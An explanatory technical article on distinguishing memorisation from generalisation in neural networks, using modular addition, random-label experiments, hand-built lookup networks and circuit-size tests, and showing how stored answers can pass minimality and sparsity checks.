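# Distinguishing memorisation from generalisation in neural networks with compression and sparsity tests

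## What it means for a network to memorise or to generalise

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. To train one, a programmer gives it examples with known answers, and an algorithm changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs match those answers. The network can reach this point in two ways. It may memorise, which means storing something about each example that gives the right answer for that example but does not carry over to others. Or it may generalise, in which case its weights carry out one computation, called a general mechanism, that gives right answers on many inputs, including inputs that never occurred in training. Both kinds of network can behave identically on the training examples, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

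The running example is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For example, 41 + 96 gives 24. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such pairs. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) introduced tasks of this type, treating them as tables with blanks for the network to fill in. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol without digits, so nothing in the input indicates that 42 comes after 41. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version with 113. It used 30% of the pairs (3,831) for training and kept the other 8,938 as held-out data, which are examples from the same source that are not used in training.

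A table with 3,831 rows, one for each training pair, gets every training pair right. It has no entries for the held-out pairs, where a blind guess is right about once in 113 tries. The rule "add, then subtract 113 if necessary" covers all 12,769 pairs and fits on one line. An intermediate case is a table that ignores the order of the two numbers. It would also answer about three in ten of the held-out pairs without doing any addition, because it contains the same pairs in reverse order.

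### The rule inside a trained network

Nanda and colleagues used a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It has about 226,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes. One layer has 512 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its incoming values and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A unit's output for a given input to the network is called its activation. After training, the weights are fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

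The network's weights implement a procedure that adds by rotating. For each of five frequencies k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in this network), the network turns the number a into an angle of 2πka/113, which it represents by a sine and a cosine, and does the same with b. It then uses trigonometric identities to get the sine and cosine of the sum of the two angles. For every candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the remainder of a + b after division by 113. With a single frequency, the margin would be thin, because the best wrong candidate scores 0.998. But different candidates come close at different frequencies, so only the right answer has a high total once the network sums the five waves. Although nobody adds this way by hand, it is a general mechanism because the same procedure works for every pair.

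To explain a network, researchers first divide it into components, which may be units, connections between units (edges), directions in the space of activations, or pieces of a weight matrix. A circuit is a set of components that together produce some behaviour. The standard check on a proposed circuit is ablation, which means switching a component off, or replacing it with something uninformative, and seeing how the output changes. When Nanda and colleagues ablated any one of the five frequencies, the network's loss (the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%. These results are strong evidence for the proposed circuit in this network, but they don't automatically apply to other networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports, in its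 review of later work, that a change in the training settings can produce a different circuit for the same sums.

### Why perfect training accuracy shows nothing

Training accuracy alone does not show whether a network has memorised or generalised. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one, so one frog might be labelled "truck" and another "ship". No rule connects the images to such labels, so a network can only get them right by storing them. An image network of the Inception family, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels and 9.78% accuracy on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels and the same training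 settings, it also reached 100% in training, but 85.75% on the test images.

Not every network fitted the random labels perfectly. Two of the other networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments reached training accuracies of 99.82% and 99.34%. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, the figure was 95.20%, though Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the random labels and suspected that some tuning would close the gap. These shortfalls don't weaken the argument, because a network that can store 95% of over a million arbitrary labels has ample capacity to memorise.

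They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples, where d is the number of input values per example. For the addition task, n is 3,831 and d is 226 (each number enters as a list of 113 zeros and ones), so 7,888 weights would be enough. The transformer has almost thirty times as many and could store its training set outright. Inspecting its weights and activations, or testing it on held-out pairs, shows that it learned to use rotations instead.

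This result shows that networks *can* memorise, and that a network can get a perfect training score without having learned any rule. It does not show that networks memorise when a rule is available, and the 85.75% is evidence against that. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a recent re-reading of these experiments, describes the puzzle as a learning algorithm that generalises well even though its class of possible models is not simple. So a network's size and type do not determine whether it memorises or generalises, and neither does the existence of a rule in the data. Power and colleagues trained networks on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which follows a rule just as addition does, but within their training budget the networks only memorised, even with 95% of the table to train on.

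### Which comes first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, accepted Zhang's findings and asked whether networks learn real data the same way they learn noise. They trained the same network from 100 random starting points for a single epoch (one pass through the training data) and recorded which of 1,000 examples it got wrong. With real data, the network got some examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. The examples differed much less with random data. This would be expected if the network learns patterns that some real examples fit better than others. If it only stored individual examples, they should all be about equally hard to learn.

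Their other main experiment mixed the two, with random labels on 20% to 80% of the training images. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then declined as it went on to fit the noise. The network therefore learned the simple patterns first and stored the exceptions later. A later survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), regards this order as well supported and offers the explanation that examples sharing a pattern push the weights in the same direction, while the pushes from noisy examples partly cancel out.

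In the addition task, memorisation came first. Nanda's network memorised its 3,831 pairs within about 1,400 epochs, but held-out accuracy stayed low until roughly epoch 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100%, a late jump known as grokking. The most likely explanation for the difference, though neither group tested it, is that addition modulo 113 has no easy partial pattern. An image with a lot of blue in it is more likely to be a ship, whereas knowing that the first number is 41 leaves all 113 remainders equally likely. Whatever the reason, the finding that networks learn patterns first applies to certain kinds of data, so one cannot assume that early training is free of memorisation or that late training is full of it.

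Arpit and colleagues defined memorisation operationally, as whatever networks do when they train on noise. A network trained this way does not necessarily store each example separately. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) showed that such networks still learn properties of the images, enough that training on random labels can give the network a head start on a later task. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, measured how many times a network has to see each randomly labelled image before it has memorised 95% of them. If it stored every example separately, the size of the training set should make no difference. Their fitted curve gives nearly 60 presentations per image for a set of 3,125 images and about 36 for the full 50,000. The effect appeared even when the images were random pixels with nothing in common, and they do not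 know its cause. "Memorisation" should therefore be kept distinct from "lookup solution", which here means a solution with a separate part for each training example. Every lookup solution memorises, but a network can also memorise without having a separate part for each example.

### Labels, texts and facts

In work on language models, "memorise" has further meanings, and evidence about one does not settle the others. A network that has memorised a *label* holds a link between one input and one of a few classes, as in Zhang's experiments and the addition table. A language model that has memorised a *text* can continue a passage from its training data word for word. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, reports that this involves more than copying, since models also piece passages together from several near-duplicates.

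To make use of a fact, a model needs both memorisation and generalisation. No rule yields the year of a particular treaty, so a model that gives the right year must have stored it. But the stored year is of little use unless the model can also produce it in response to a question whose wording never occurred in training. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) first trains a model to memorise facts by rote and then trains it on their meaning, after which the model can generalise from the memorised facts. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that many realistic tasks need both abilities at once, and contrasts them with addition, where memorising a list of sums is plainly worse than learning the rule.

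How to interpret a measurement of memorisation depends on the task. The survey reports that, of the tasks it compares, answering factual questions shows the strongest memorisation effect, and that the effect grows with model size. This would be a bad sign in arithmetic, but answering factual questions mostly requires memorisation. The proper held-out test for facts is therefore to reword questions from the training data, since a model can't be expected to derive a fact that wasn't in its training data.

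### The network and the explanation of the network

Interpretability researchers usually want an explanation of a network to reproduce the output with as few components as possible (minimality), to have only a few components active on any one input (per-example sparsity), and to use components whose function a person can describe. The five frequencies do well on all three criteria. Unfortunately, so does a table, which has easily readable rows such as "if the input is 41 and 96, answer 24".

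Both a network and an explanation of it can memorise. Suppose the network adds by rotation, but an analyst cuts its weights into thousands of pieces and finds one that is active only for 41 + 96, another only for 7 + 80, and so on through the training set. The analyst's account matches the network on every training pair, but it describes a lookup table that the network does not contain. The opposite error is also possible. At epoch 1,400 Nanda's network had memorised, but an analyst who saw only its training outputs could have concluded that it adds modulo 113, because that explanation matches all 3,831 of them.

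To test whether a network has memorised, one can compare its outputs on held-out inputs with the right answers, though this check has limits. To test whether an explanation of the network has memorised, one compares the explanation's predictions with the network's actual outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct, on inputs that the analyst did not use to construct the explanation. If the network gets 50 + 90 wrong, a good explanation predicts that wrong answer.

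Whether a table looks better than the rotation procedure depends on whether one counts the work per example or the size of the whole solution. To answer 41 + 96, the table uses a single row, while the rotation procedure runs through all five frequencies, as it does for every pair. But the whole table has 3,831 rows, and since picking one of 113 answers takes 6.8 bits, the answers alone take about 26,000 bits. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) uses the same task with 60% of the pairs in training. The table then needs 7,661 rows, while the rule stays the same length. Freeborn treats this growth as the sign of memorisation, because the size of the solution depends on the amount of data when it should depend on the complexity of the regularity behind the data. Total description length makes this idea exact by counting the bits needed to state the whole solution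 once, plus the bits needed to correct its errors.

Some methods for explaining networks minimise complexity per example. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) divides a network's weights into components that should be faithful to the original network, minimal and simple. It aims to minimise the description length of the components used *per data point*. Its complexity penalty for an input adds up the ranks of the weight matrices (roughly, how many independent directions each one uses) over the components active on that input, so inactive components add nothing. Three thousand components that are each active on one input can therefore incur a smaller penalty than five that are active on every input. The faithfulness requirement still restricts which components the method can propose.

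## Building a network that is known to memorise

If the network that adds by rotation passes a test for general mechanisms, the result only counts as evidence if a network that had memorised the same sums would fail. The simplest way to find out is to run the test first on a memorising control, which is a network built or trained so that it can only memorise. If the control also passes, the test cannot distinguish the two kinds of network.

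A control network can be built by hand or trained on random labels. Choosing every weight by hand leaves no doubt about how the network works, though training might never produce anything like it. A network trained on random labels gets its weights from the same process as the networks under study, but finding out how it stores its answers is a separate research problem. A test that detects memorisation in one control can miss it in the other, so it is worth testing both.

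### A lookup network for addition

The hand-built control for addition modulo 113 has a single layer of units between input and output. Each number enters as a one-hot list, meaning 113 values that are all 0 except for a 1 in the position of that number. Let x_a be the value that is 1 when the first number is a, and x_b the value that is 1 when the second number is b. For each training pair (a, b), the network has one unit that computes

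ReLU(x_a + x_b − 1)

where ReLU is the usual name for the rule that turns negative sums into zero. If both numbers are present, the unit outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one is present, the sum is 0, and if neither is, the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

Each unit has one output weight of 1, which connects it to the right answer for its pair. Suppose 41 + 96 is in the training set. Given that input, the unit for this pair outputs 1 and the other 3,830 units output 0, so candidate 24 gets a total of 1 and the other 112 candidates get 0. The same happens for every training pair, so training accuracy is 100%, with exactly one active unit per example. A held-out pair doesn't contain both of any unit's numbers, so every unit outputs 0. All 113 candidates then tie at 0, and the network can do no better than a random guess.

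The output weights should be larger if loss is measured as well as accuracy. Networks usually turn their outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. With an output weight of 1, the right answer to a memorised pair ranks first but gets a probability of only 2.4%. A weight of 10 raises this to 99.5%, and the outputs on held-out pairs are still all zero.

The lookup network has about 1.3 million weights, counting every entry in its weight matrices, which makes it nearly six times the size of Nanda's transformer. All but 15,324 of these weights are zero, since each unit needs only two input weights, the constant −1 and one output weight. Nothing in the construction uses addition, so the same units would still work if the 3,831 answers were scrambled, and only the destinations of the output weights would change.

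The silence results from the constant −1 and is not necessary for memorisation. With −0.5 instead, a unit also outputs 0.5 when only one of its two numbers is present, and about 68 units are active on a typical training pair. Training accuracy stays at 100%, because the right answer gets 1.5 and a wrong answer can get at most 1 (0.5 from a pair with the same first number and 0.5 from a pair with the same second number). On held-out pairs, the network now gives definite answers, all of them wrong. For 41 + 50, the active units belong to pairs such as 41 + 51 or 40 + 50, which share exactly one number with it and so never have the same sum. A network that only stores answers can therefore respond to new inputs and have many active units per example.

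### Inputs that are not one-hot

The lookup unit relies on a number being either present or absent. When the input is continuous, like the brightness of a pixel, a unit with a threshold is active for everything above that threshold, so isolating one example takes several units. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give a construction for this case, which they call a memorisation gadget. It looks only at the first input value, z. For an example whose first value lies between p and p + ℓ, it combines four units:

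ψ(z) = ReLU(z − p + ℓ) − ReLU(z − p) − ReLU(z − p − ℓ) + ReLU(z − p − 2ℓ)

The first term rises from p − ℓ, and the second cancels the rise from p onwards. The third makes the total fall from p + ℓ, and the fourth stops the fall at p + 2ℓ. The result is a trapezoid of height ℓ with zero on both sides. For example, with p = 0.30 and ℓ = 0.01, z = 0.305 gives 0.015 − 0.005 = 0.01, while z = 0.35 gives 0.06 − 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.03 = 0. Multiplying ψ by δ/ℓ then adds δ to the output for that one example and doesn't change the output for the others.

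A gadget with D layers divides the m stored examples among them. If the network has s output values, every layer needs 2 + 2s + 4⌈m/D⌉ units, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Two units carry z forward, 2s carry the corrections from earlier layers, and the rest are the groups of four. Storing 100 examples in ten layers with one output value therefore takes 44 units per layer.

The trapezoids have to be extremely narrow, because no other example may fall under them. For 1,000 examples with first values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a 1% allowance for failure, the bound in the proof gives an ℓ of about three billionths. A correction of size 1 then needs weights of around 300 million. Ordinary training seems very unlikely to arrive at such weights, and Madhow and Wang don't claim that it does. They use the gadget only in a proof about networks whose weights are drawn at random from all the settings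 that fit the training data. When some of the labels are wrong, the proof needs a fairly small network that computes the true function and also reproduces the wrong labels, so they run the gadget alongside a network for the true function and add the outputs.

The gadget is still useful as a second hand-built control, because it is a lookup solution with a quite different pattern of activity. Each example has its own four units, but each unit stays active for every z above its threshold. A typical input therefore activates a large share of the layer, and most of that activity cancels out.

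### Training a control on random labels

The control for the addition task is the same transformer, trained with the same settings on the same 3,831 pairs, but with each answer replaced by a random number from 0 to 112. Training continues until the network gets every random answer right. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used similar controls for a related task, modular division. They trained small two-layer transformers on half of all the division pairs (6,328 for the modulus 113), and the same networks on random labels with the same information content, to compare how long each took.

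Memorisation took longer when the labels filled more of the network's storage capacity. The fitted curve gives about 37 epochs when the labels fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. A control may therefore need much more or much less training than the network it is meant to check, so it is better to stop each one at a fixed training accuracy than at a fixed epoch.

The random labels are needed because a large network trained on the true answers may not memorise them, even if it has room to. Song and Ye found that some networks learned division with no delay between training and held-out accuracy, even though their estimated capacity was well above the size of the table.

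Even so, not every component of a random-label network stores training data. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 random 100-bit strings, some of which appeared far more often than others. After 40,000 training steps, they replaced all the strings with new random ones. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time, so the network had evidently learned something useful for memorising in general.

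Nguyen and colleagues traced this partly to the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another. From the heads' outputs, a simple classifier could tell 1,000 new strings apart with over 80% accuracy. The memorised strings were mostly in the MLP, the block of ordinary units. After training on the second set, the network had forgotten the first, but when they restored its MLP weights from before the swap, it could again predict the first set better than chance. A researcher who used such a network as a control and looked only at the attention heads would therefore find components that do the same job on new inputs as on old ones, even though the network cannot predict a single new string.

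### One unit for many stored pairs

Nanda's transformer memorised its 3,831 pairs with 512 units, so it cannot have used a separate unit for each pair. A network can use fewer units than pairs if each unit covers a block of the table of input pairs. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025), an informal write-up on a personal website, studies this in a setting close to the addition task. The network receives two symbols, each with m possible values, and has to reproduce a random m × m table of zeros and ones.

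The report illustrates the idea with a table of three rows, 111, 010 and 101. The first symbol (0, 1 or 2) gives the row and the second gives the column. A lookup network would need six units, one for each 1 in the table, but two are enough if a unit can respond to more than one value of a symbol. One unit is active when both symbols are 0 or 2, which covers the four corners. The other is active when the first symbol is 0 or 1 and the second is 1, which covers the remaining two entries. Both units have the same form as the lookup unit, a sum of two input weights minus 1, and the output layer adds their outputs.

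In the trained networks, the solution was spread across all the units and was messier than this, with fractional weights and some units subtracting from the total. The network could learn the whole table once it had about one parameter (any adjustable value) for every two entries, or 2 bits per parameter. The best hand construction stored 1.58 bits per parameter, so the block picture does not fully explain what training found. The picture does show that ablating a unit in such a network would damage many stored answers at once. Removing part of a rule would also be expected to cause damage on many inputs.

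### Examples stored as directions

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) start from the same problem in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. A network could give every memorised sequence its own neuron, but they call this "extremely inefficient". They propose that networks instead use superposition, storing more features or examples than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Overlap normally causes interference between things that occur together. Stored examples are well suited to superposition because the network receives only one at a time.

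Their toy network has to pass 10,000 numbers through a bottleneck of two and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

x is the input, W is a matrix with 2 rows and 10,000 columns, h is the pair of numbers that W compresses x into, b is a list of constants, and x′ is the reconstruction. The transpose of the same matrix, Wᵀ, expands h back to 10,000 values. Each of the 10,000 input values represents a feature, a property that data might have. A feature is 0 with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so an example has about ten active features. Henighan and colleagues scaled every example to length 1, made training sets of T examples, and trained each network for 50,000 steps to minimise the squared difference between x and x′.

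With a small training set, the network stored the examples. Its T hidden vectors h, one for each example, formed the corners of a regular polygon. To see why this works, suppose that no two examples share an active feature and that W sends example i to corner h_i. Unpacking h_i then produces a mixture of all the examples, in which example j has weight h_i · h_j. This weight is largest for j = i and decreases as the angle between the corners grows. If the constants in b subtract the weight of the nearest neighbour, ReLU sets all the other examples to zero and leaves only example i.

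With five examples, the corners are 72° apart, and a neighbour's weight is 0.31 times the largest. As the number of examples T grows, neighbouring corners get closer and the vectors must get longer to keep the same margin. For exact reconstruction, their squared length must be 1/(1 − cos(2π/T)), which is about 1.4 for five examples and 46 for thirty. With unlimited numerical precision, this scheme can store any number of such examples in two dimensions.

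With a large training set, the network stored features and no longer stored examples. Five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the rest. To follow the change, Henighan and colleagues calculated how much of a dimension each example has to itself:

D_i = ‖h_i‖² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²

where ĥ_i is h_i scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all training examples. An example with a direction of its own scores 1, and each corner of a regular polygon in two dimensions scores 2/T. The same formula applied to the columns of W gives the score for each feature. As T increased, the examples' scores followed 2/T downwards, and eventually the scores of five features rose. These stayed noticeably below the 2/5 of a perfect pentagon, which Henighan and colleagues put down to the other 9,995 features, each of which adds a little to the sum. At intermediate sizes neither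 picture is tidy, and the error on new data gets worse before it gets better, a pattern that researchers call double descent. The bump also appeared with more than two hidden dimensions, and strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed it.

In the networks trained on small datasets, the columns of W, one for each feature, were scattered with no clear shape, while the hidden vectors of the training examples in the same network formed a clean polygon. An analyst who finds a neat geometric arrangement in a network's activations therefore still has to work out whether the corners represent features or training examples.

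Two outside researchers repeated the experiment, and their results were published alongside the paper. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but at different training set sizes. His networks switched to representing features at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original, and the disorderly middle regime began at about 100 instead of 700. His test loss in that regime reached 5,000, while the original peaked at about 1.01. Neither he nor the original group could find the cause. He also showed that the switch to features happened once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training set, regardless of the strength of the weight decay. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, each active ten times as often, and got double descent with very similar arrangements. The regimes therefore seem to be reproducible, but the training set sizes at which they begin depend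 on the setup.

It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary networks. Henighan and colleagues chose the task to produce an extreme version of the effect, tuned the training carefully, and describe their account as naive. The polygons are cleanest when examples have almost nothing in common, whereas in the addition task 41 + 96 shares a number with 41 + 50 and every other pair in its row. Chris Olah, one of the original group, tried a modified version of the score on a network with 512 hidden units trained on handwritten digits. A few training images, which tended to be odd-looking outliers, scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones. He thought the network might have memorised them, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

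### How much a network can store

If stored examples can share units and directions, the number of units is a poor guide to how many examples a network could hold. *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris and colleagues, 2025) measures capacity in bits instead. It separates unintended memorisation, the information a model has about its particular training set, from generalisation, the information it has about the process that generated the data. Random strings have no regularity to learn, so any information a model has about them must be memorised.

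The bits come from comparing the network's predictions with blind guessing. In Song and Ye's version for labels, an example with V possible answers contributes

log₂ V + log₂ p

where p is the probability that the network gives to the right one. With 113 possible answers, an example that the network gets right with certainty counts for 6.8 bits. At a probability of one half it counts for 5.8 bits, and at 1/113, the level of a blind guess, for nothing. Adding this up over the training set gives the total amount memorised. One then trains the network on larger and larger random sets until the total stops rising, and divides that maximum by the number of parameters. For language models of the GPT type, Morris and colleagues arrive at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

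Other groups get lower figures. Song and Ye measured 0.785 bits per parameter with the same method in their small transformers, and Nguyen and colleagues estimate 0.5 to 1. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found 2 bits for facts such as the capital of a country, even after they rounded each weight to 8 bits. The amount of training explains some of the variation. In their experiments, models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact occurred 1,000 times in training, but 1 bit when it occurred 100 times.

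That comparison comes from Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, who question whether a fixed rate per parameter is the right description. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise N random facts, with up to 40,000 passes through the data and a thorough search for good training settings. The width it needed grew only with the logarithm of N. For 49,920 facts, about 4,600 parameters were enough, not counting the embedding table. But that table has a row of weights for every entity and relation, and at this size it made up 99% of the network. With the table included, the rate levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had done, the parameters outside the table had to grow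 faster than the number of facts. Measured capacity therefore depends partly on how well someone trained the network.

For the addition task, these disagreements make no practical difference. Even at 0.5 bits per parameter, storing the 26,000 bits of answers would take about 52,000 parameters, less than a quarter of the number in Nanda's transformer.

A network's capacity is evidence against memorisation only if the network is too small to store the answers. Song and Ye came close to such a case. For several moduli, including 113, the smallest networks that mastered division had slightly fewer parameters than they should need to store the training labels at 0.785 bits per parameter, which suggests that they had learned something more compact than a table of answers. But the margin was small, and 0.785 is only the rate that training achieved. Basareh and colleagues review theoretical results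 showing that a transformer can in principle store N facts with a number of parameters that grows roughly as the square root of N.

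## Minimality and sparsity tests, and why stored examples pass them

A network's capacity only limits how much it could have stored. More often, researchers measure how much of a network a behaviour uses, because they expect a real mechanism to be small. They commonly do this in four ways. A circuit search looks for the smallest set of components that still reproduces the behaviour when everything else is ablated. An activity count measures how many units are active on each input, and a weight count measures how many weights are nonzero. A pruning test deletes the weights or units that seem least important, often those with the smallest values, and measures accuracy again.

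All four help to locate a behaviour in a network. They are misleading when an analyst treats a small number as evidence that the network has learned a rule, because a stored answer can be smaller than any rule.

### The lookup network under each count

The hand-built lookup network for addition needs only one of its 3,831 units to answer 41 + 96. Apart from its constant of −1, this unit has three non-zero weights, two from the inputs and one to the answer, so the circuit has just three of the network's approximately 1.3 million weights.

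This circuit passes the usual ablation checks. If an analyst ablates the other 3,830 units, the network still answers 24. If the analyst ablates only this unit, the network can no longer answer 41 + 96 but still gets every other training pair right. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros, as many researchers prefer, doesn't change these results. Each of the other units then outputs a constant 1/3,831. Together they add about 0.009 to every candidate's total, while this unit adds a further 1 to the right answer's.

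A search on a single pair can even delete too much. If the search can also remove the constant, the weight from 96 becomes unnecessary, and the remaining circuit answers 24 whenever the first number is 41. This circuit is smaller and still correct on the only input tested, but it is a worse description of what the unit does.

The activity count also favours the lookup network, in which only one unit is active for each training pair. For Nanda's transformer, a rough estimate is that 256 of the 512 units are active, because each unit's input rises and falls like a wave as the two numbers change, and a wave centred on zero is positive half the time. The true number depends on how far the waves are off-centre, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 200 to change the ranking. For the weight count, about 99% of the lookup network's weights are zero, and a pruning test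 could delete them all without changing any output.

The result changes if the circuit has to reproduce the whole training set. Each stored pair needs its own unit, so keeping 85% of the answers takes 3,257 units and keeping all of them takes 3,831. The rotation procedure uses the same five frequencies for one pair as for all of them.

### A 14-edge circuit for recited text

Trained networks can have small circuits for memorised material too. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the circuits that GPT-Neo-125m, a small language model, uses to recite memorised text. They took about 16 million Wikipedia passages from its training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, and kept the 4,047 passages whose next 50 tokens it reproduced exactly. They then shortened these openings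 until the model stopped reciting, to find the points where a single token determines whether it produces the memorised text or new text.

One of their two tasks isolates what keeps a recitation going, by comparing two versions of the same opening. In one example, the memorised version ends in "a Pakistani field", which the model continues with "hockey", as in the training text. The other version ends in "a Pakistani politician", which is the model's own preference and leads away from that text. Lasy and colleagues copied activations from one version to the other along selected edges and scored the effect as

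faithfulness = (m − b′)/(b − b′)

where b is the model's score on the version that supplies the activations, b′ is its score on the version that receives them, and m is its score after the copying. A value of 1 means that copying along these few edges has the same effect as copying along all of them. They estimated the importance of each edge and searched for the smallest number of edges with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

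The smallest circuit had 14 edges, or 0.04% of the roughly 32,500 in the model. Its faithfulness was 0.98 for stopping a recitation and 1.00 for restoring one, while random sets of edges scored close to zero. Lasy and colleagues were still sceptical of such a small circuit and tested it further.

They first tried it on their other task, which isolates the decision to start reciting. Its faithfulness there was only 0.41 in one direction and 0.38 in the other, and even the 0.38 looks too high. The copying should have raised a score from 9.4 to 13.02, but in their results the score fell to 8.06, which gives a faithfulness of about −0.37 by the formula. A 141-edge circuit for the decision to start transferred much better, with faithfulness of 1.00 and 0.99 on the task of keeping a recitation going.

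They also tried the 14 edges on text from other sources. On Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, the memorised token was the model's top choice 90.5% of the time, and copying along the 14 edges reduced this to 4.5%. Restoring a recitation worked less well. The alternative token's share fell from 82.3% to 8.2%, which is the change the faithfulness score measured, but the model chose the memorised token only 23.8% of the time. When they replaced activations with zeros or averages, the accuracies fell to 0.15% or less. They took this as a sign that the circuit depends heavily on their specially constructed pairs.

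Circuit size also depended on the combination of scores used. For the decision to start reciting, one combination gave a circuit with 141 edges and another gave one with 3,769, both with a faithfulness above 0.85.

So pure recitation can pass a circuit-size test with a nearly perfect score. The 14 edges probably don't contain the text, though, because edges in this search run between whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and a block can store a lot of text without adding an edge. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small circuit triggers the recitation, while the text is stored across much of the model.

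### Memorised labels depend on fewer units

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, compared memorised and ordinary examples within the same network. They mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a ResNet-9 image network until it fitted nearly all of them. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images, they then removed units one at a time until the prediction changed, always choosing the unit that mattered most for that image and least for a random batch of others. A unit here is a channel, meaning all the values that one image filter produces.

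Predictions on mislabelled images changed after an average of 5.1 components were removed, compared with 15.7 for correctly labelled images. For more than 90% of the mislabelled images, fewer than ten removals were enough. Average accuracy on the rest of the training set was also 10% higher after these removals than after those for correctly labelled images. Interpretability researchers would normally consider it a good result to find so few components with such a specific effect.

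Maini and colleagues used the count to detect memorisation. In a random pair of one mislabelled and one correctly labelled image, the mislabelled image needs fewer removals about 89% of the time, so a small number of critical units was evidence *for* memorisation in this experiment. Two existing methods, based on when a network learns an image and how quickly it forgets it, reach 87% and 93%.

The number of removals it takes to break an answer can differ from the number of units that are enough to produce it. A highly redundant general mechanism might still produce the answer after fourteen removals, even though a handful of its units would be enough on their own. Researchers use both numbers as signs of a well-localised mechanism, and in the lookup network both are one.

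The critical units were scattered over many layers, in similar places for both kinds of image. To concentrate the memorisation, Maini and colleagues trained further networks in which some units were always available and each image had a small extra set available only when that image came up. On CIFAR-10, such a network fitted 99.3% of the wrong labels, but only 3.1% after they switched off the image-specific units. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Most of the correctly labelled images that the network now misclassified were ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labelled in the original dataset.

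Sparsity alone did nothing of the kind. A network with only 40% of its weights still fitted 99.8% of the wrong labels.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

One can train a network to have small circuits instead of searching for them in an ordinary network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with transformers that predict Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also limited activations, so that about one in four was non-zero.

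To measure circuit size, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they learned an on/off switch for every node, where a node is a single unit, a single attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one of the model's shared channels. Switching a node off fixed it at its average activation. They trained the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on, then compared the smallest circuits with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer.

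The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One unit detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then carries this information to the end of the string. The procedure works whatever the string contains, so it is a general mechanism for this task. Its size doesn't show this, because a lookup unit that reads two numbers and writes one answer has only 4 nodes and 3 edges by the same count.

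Gao and colleagues write that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability". They spent about one researcher-day working out what each of three circuits did. One of these decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and lead the model to close a nested list with a single bracket. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is much better evidence of a mechanism than the edge count, because it concerns inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

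They also checked that ablating a circuit's nodes ruins performance on its task. This check is sensible, but the lookup unit also passes it. They don't claim that their circuits are fully faithful, and they say the circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which researchers swap activations that an explanation treats as equivalent and check whether the output stays the same.

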